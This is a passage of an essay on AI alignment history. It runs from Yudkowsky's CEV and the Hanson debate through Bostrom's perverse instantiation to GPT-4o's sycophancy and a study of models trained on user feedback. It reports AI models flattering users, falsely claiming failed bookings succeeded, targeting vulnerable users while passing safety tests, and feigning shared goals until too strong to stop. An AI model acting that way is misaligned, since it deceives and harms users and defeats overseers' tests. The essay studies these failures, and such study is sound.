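- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the wish if he hated Steve less.
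- **If they had grown up farther together.** People form their values among other people, so the AI should not model each of them deciding alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many strongly agree and few strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

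An AI like this could serve the pebblesorters without anyone telling it about primes. It would not impose bliss that people would refuse if they knew more, but it might provide bliss if the hedonists turned out to be right about what people would choose.

The document doesn't give a method for working out a person's volition. Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He expected the text to be out of date within weeks, then added that this had happened in two days. A commenter on a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, complained of having heard nothing since about progress in the theory.

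It is also unclear whether everyone's wishes would cohere, or what would happen if one person's values came to dominate. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that a dictator's extrapolated values would still be no worse than those of a random non-human mammal, which is a low standard. A May 2026 LessWrong post is titled "Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad". Combining people's values is also risky. In one variant, delegates for each person bargain over the outcome, which would give extra influence to anyone who wants others to suffer. This flaw went unnoticed for years.

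### Proofs, and Robin Hanson's objection

An AI that can rewrite its own program could also lose its goal when it does so. Yudkowsky wanted its makers to prove that the original program had the right goal and that every change the AI made to itself would preserve that goal. In 2004 he called keeping a goal stable in this way "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", and thought it was harder to find a goal that wouldn't lead the AI to wipe out humanity.

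Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-blogger, was doubtful. In the comments on "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" he asked how parents get their children to pursue parental values, how a non-profit stays true to its founders, and how a nation binds its government several generations later. All of them have some success, but it is clearly limited. Hanson thought that anyone hoping to pass values on to an AI should learn from these methods and expect similar limits.

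Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he would prove theorems about programs running on "effectively deterministic hardware". He said that parents and founders try to influence vast processes they didn't create by "beating on them with a damp sponge", whereas a programmer chooses every 1 and 0 that the AI starts with. He compared Hanson's question to asking how a space shuttle could reach the Moon when no horse has ever jumped more than a few metres.

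The analogy is a good answer to the claim that old limits must carry over. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the related point that people have always passed information down with some corruption, whereas advanced AI could preserve whole minds and consult them about new choices. But a proof would preserve a mistaken goal as faithfully as a correct one, and parents and founders, too, have to decide which values are worth passing on. Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that the makers write the AI's program and understand it well enough to prove things about it.

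Hanson made a similar complaint in his last comment. He described the plan as building "a provably friendly God to rule us all", and said that it depended on assumptions many people doubted and would be extremely hard even if those assumptions held. He thought it reasonable to plan for other scenarios as well. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent the rest of the year arguing about how AI would arrive, in posts that later became a book.

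Yudkowsky still held to the plan in October 2013. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said then that civilization wasn't handling the problem, so the mission of his institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was to "just go do it". By June 2022 he no longer expected to succeed. He wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that the problems might be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people were not on course to solve them in time.

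## How did the examples become "perverse instantiation", and would an advanced AI behave that way?

Six years after Yudkowsky's post, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which an AI meets its stated goal in a way that defeats its makers' intentions. Bostrom counts it among the "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and so leave no second try. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, adds that a malignant failure requires a lot of success first, because the makers have to build an extraordinarily capable AI.

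The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) quoted five of Bostrom's examples in a review article also titled *Superintelligence*. Most of the five closely match one of Yudkowsky's three problems.

| The AI's goal | What the AI does | Nearest problem in the 2008 post |
|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses people's faces into constant smiles | Problem 1: smiles have causes other than happiness |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles | Problem 1, after a patch |
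| Make us happy | Puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains | Problem 3: more happiness isn't always right |
| Avoid the pangs of a bad conscience | Removes whatever produces guilt | Problem 1: guilt can stop for reasons other than good behaviour |
| Maximise future reward | Takes over its reward signal and holds it at the maximum | Problem 1, in the form of wireheading |

None of the five is a clear case of Problem 2, in which the AI has the wrong idea of what happiness is. Bostrom covers that problem elsewhere in the book. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted an AI to promote it would have to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses.

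Goertzel thought that nearly all the core ideas in Bostrom's book had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's writing. He didn't trace the smile examples, and Bostrom may have arrived at them himself, though he had co-edited the 2008 book that contained Yudkowsky's smiley faces. The general idea is much older than either of them. It appears in stories about genies and King Midas, and Jack Williamson applied it to machines in his 1947 story "With Folded Hands". The robots in the story are meant to "guard men from harm", so they keep people in playpens and lobotomise those who are unhappy about it. Yudkowsky acknowledged the story in his post.

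According to a summary of the chapter by the IEET, a technology think tank, programmers miss these outcomes because of their mental filters. Someone who hears "make people smile" thinks of jokes and never considers paralysis. An AI without those filters would compare the two methods by how well they work.

Bostrom argues that a more modest goal need not help. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After counting them, it estimates a one in a million chance that it has miscounted. If success is worth 1, a recount that halves this chance raises its expected score by only 0.0000005, but doing nothing would add zero, so the AI keeps counting and builds more computers to check its work. Even if its makers told it to stop once it was 95 per cent sure of success, Bostrom argues, it might reach 95 per cent in a way that no human would choose.

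A commenter in the reading group suggested telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The commenter argued that if the AI couldn't understand the part about not killing people, there was no reason to think it would understand "make ten paperclips" either.

### Would it know what people meant?

Hibbard had complained in 2006 that Yudkowsky's AI was too clever to mistake a smiley face for a human one. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, developed the objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Davis thought that understanding ethics as people do today was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, and a manipulator who doesn't know what people consider moral is at a great disadvantage. Davis also couldn't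 see why it would be technically difficult to get an AI that understood human morality to follow it.

Davis suggested picking a group of admirable people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They should be dead, so that the AI can't change their minds. This improves on "make people happy" because it limits what the AI may do and gives it nothing to maximise. It also doesn't need a complete list of what is valuable, since almost any admirable person would have disapproved of replacing humanity with contented beings in jars. Davis meant it only as a minimum standard, and admitted that it would need an AI with very powerful understanding. He said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself.

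Goertzel thought perverse instantiation was a problem for the simplistic designs Bostrom had in mind, in which programmers give a maximiser an explicit goal. He thought another kind of AI might absorb human values by dealing with people, though he granted that it could learn the wrong lessons. He also thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treated a possible disaster as a likely one. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to turn into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody spends much time worrying about it.

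Bostrom had already answered the point about understanding. He agreed that the AI might know that people did not mean electrodes. But its goal would be to make them happy, and their intentions would matter to it only as a means to that goal. It might study those intentions so that it could pretend to share them until it was too strong to stop.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a fuller reply in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that programmers would start with a "seed" AI that later improves itself into a superintelligence. The seed may not be able to interpret an instruction such as "be friendly", so the programmers have to specify its goals in code. By the time the AI is clever enough to understand what they meant, it is already pursuing the goals they coded. Bensinger left open that an AI could be made to care about its makers' intentions, but he thought that anyone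 who found code that reliably did this would have solved the problem of Friendly AI.

This is a good answer to Davis, who inferred what the AI would do from what it would understand without explaining how its makers would connect the two. But it assumes that the AI gets its goal before it understands people. If people could first build a machine that understood them well and wasn't dangerous, they could use its understanding when they gave a dangerous one its goal.

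Others accepted the danger and looked for a better instruction. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposed telling the AI to love humanity, much as Hibbard had in 2001. Hibbard relied on a machine that recognised happy faces, whereas Prinzing relies on the AI to understand love better as it becomes more intelligent. He cites studies in which people associate love with trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect, and find it contradictory to say that you can love someone without caring about their well-being for its own sake. An honest AI would presumably tell the parents in Yudkowsky's example that their daughter's ship was lost. Because it would love everyone equally, it also wouldn't hurt one person to please another.

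Prinzing's plan relies on "love" as Hibbard's relied on "happiness", and love looks like another magical category. Prinzing assumes that the AI has already learned the concept, which skips Problem 2. He also notes that a religious zealot might forcibly convert people, sincerely believing it was good for them, so a loving AI would need sensible views about well-being too. It would have to know whom to love as well. Prinzing isn't sure whether that should include fetuses and animals, and suggests that the AI might have to work it out.

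### Barnett's argument from language models

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, reversed the order that Bensinger had assumed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could give reasonable answers to ethical questions but was far from able to take over the world. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should see alignment as easier than they had before.

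Barnett agreed that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. His argument was about something between understanding and caring, a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that understood values might lie about them or keep quiet, but GPT-4 would give its judgements when asked. Barnett thought those judgements were nearly as good as an average person's. A programmer could then use them as the AI's goal instead of having to define happiness in terms of memory addresses.

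He had good evidence that MIRI had expected this step to be hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares said this was pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

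Barnett also relied on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, someone in a wheelchair has a device that can bring about any outcome they can specify. Their mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so they tell it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

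In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the post, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the device is not an AI, and that the post was about how much information human values contain, which matters because it affects how much the makers have to get into what a superintelligence *wants*. He said he had never thought a superintelligence would find people hard to predict. One LessWrong reviewer thought it implausible to deny that the post was a parable about AI. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction between what a superintelligence wants and what it can predict in 2023, in the comments on Barnett's post. Barnett had replied that he never said MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

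Much of that thread is about who had said what, but some of it discusses whether a function like Barnett's would help. With GPT-4 available, the code for a good goal could be very short, since it would only have to ask the model what is good and do that. One commenter replied that an AI could also phone a random number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Another thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the background to its decisions, while an AI built from a language model would have the model's understanding in the same system that makes its plans.

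Another commenter argued that the right goal needs to be simple relative to the wrong ones. As an AI's model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify, including the bad ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two goals fit the training data equally well and that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If "what is good for people" takes 60 bits and "what people approve of" takes 50, training is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the second. A better model of the world might save 30 bits on each, but the ratio would stay the same. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they might favour the good goal.

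Vojta Kovarik thought that Barnett had misrepresented MIRI's position, but still believed that current language models care about people's preferences. Kovarik thought the hard part is making powerful AIs care robustly, so that they don't drift into maximising approval and they keep caring when someone makes them pursue a goal much harder and for much longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also put the difficulty there in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AIs rather than writing their goals line by line, so an AI can end up with strange drives that nobody chose, however well it understands people. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is somewhat more hopeful. It says that image models can make mistakes no human would, yet still be reliable enough for real use, and suggests that AIs with alien motives might be similar. But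 it also says that depending on this with AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous.

### What the 2008 post supports

"Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" gives Barnett some support, because Yudkowsky treated specifying happiness as a difficulty of its own. He wrote that the boundary people would draw around happiness is "not trivial information to infuse into the AI", and asked whether its makers would have thought to show it a tiny happy agent or discuss chimpanzees with it. He reached his third problem only by supposing that some "deep and technical art" had conveyed the concept. He also seems to have pictured an AI that learned the word from examples its makers had chosen. A language model instead learns from text in which people have already argued about many strange cases, probably including the ones in his post.

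Other passages fit Yudkowsky's later account. The concept of happiness was supposed to go into the AI's utility function, not just its model of the world. When he explained why a superintelligence might not reject the tiny agents as stupid, he pointed to its preferences, not to a failure to understand the complaint. On his view, then, the makers of an AI that could explain happiness perfectly would still have most of their work to do.

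He also doubted that an AI's makers could check its idea of happiness by inspecting it, because they might not notice if one of 15 relevant considerations was missing. The same doubt applies to Barnett's function. GPT-4's answers to ordinary moral questions are good evidence about ordinary cases, but a superintelligence that used those answers as its goal would search for the highest-scoring outcome, which could be very unlike any case that people had checked.

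A year later, Barnett restated his view more simply. He wrote that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a flawed goal to a literal extreme, but that language models usually do what their users mean. This is true, and it counts against applying Bostrom's examples directly to such models. But these models have failed in a different way when companies trained them to please people.

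### Models trained on approval

Nobody has built the AI that Hibbard described in 2001, but training a language model on users' approval is close to rewarding it for smiles. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that went wrong. For an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the reward signals it combines in reinforcement learning.

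OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's standard tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

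This is Problem 1 on a small scale. Users usually approve of an answer because it helps them, just as people usually smile because they are happy, but they also approve of flattery. GPT-4o had already learned this shortcut, though Yudkowsky expected such shortcuts only from a powerful AI. This failure was in one respect less dangerous than the one he imagined, because OpenAI could still reverse it.

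OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would change its use of feedback so that long-term user satisfaction counted heavily. That should reduce the reward for flattery. But as Hibbard conceded in 2012, an AI could also maximise long-term satisfaction by changing people.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested approval more directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained it on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They used 128,000 opening prompts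 across four settings:

- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
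- **Politics.** The user asks about a political topic. The model learned to agree with the user's views, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds. Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only some users who did. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and made the rest independent. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

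The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because Williams and colleagues designed them to, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. It also tests only Problem 1. The ratings came from outside the model, so it never had to decide whether something like a tiny happy agent counts as happy, as in Problem 2. No one gave it the exact human concept of happiness to maximise, as in Problem 3. The model may only have picked up habits that earned approval, rather than pursuing approval itself. When the researchers gave it a hidden place to reason before answering, some of its reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it made up justifications for whatever the training had rewarded.

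Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing safety training into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it raised the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.
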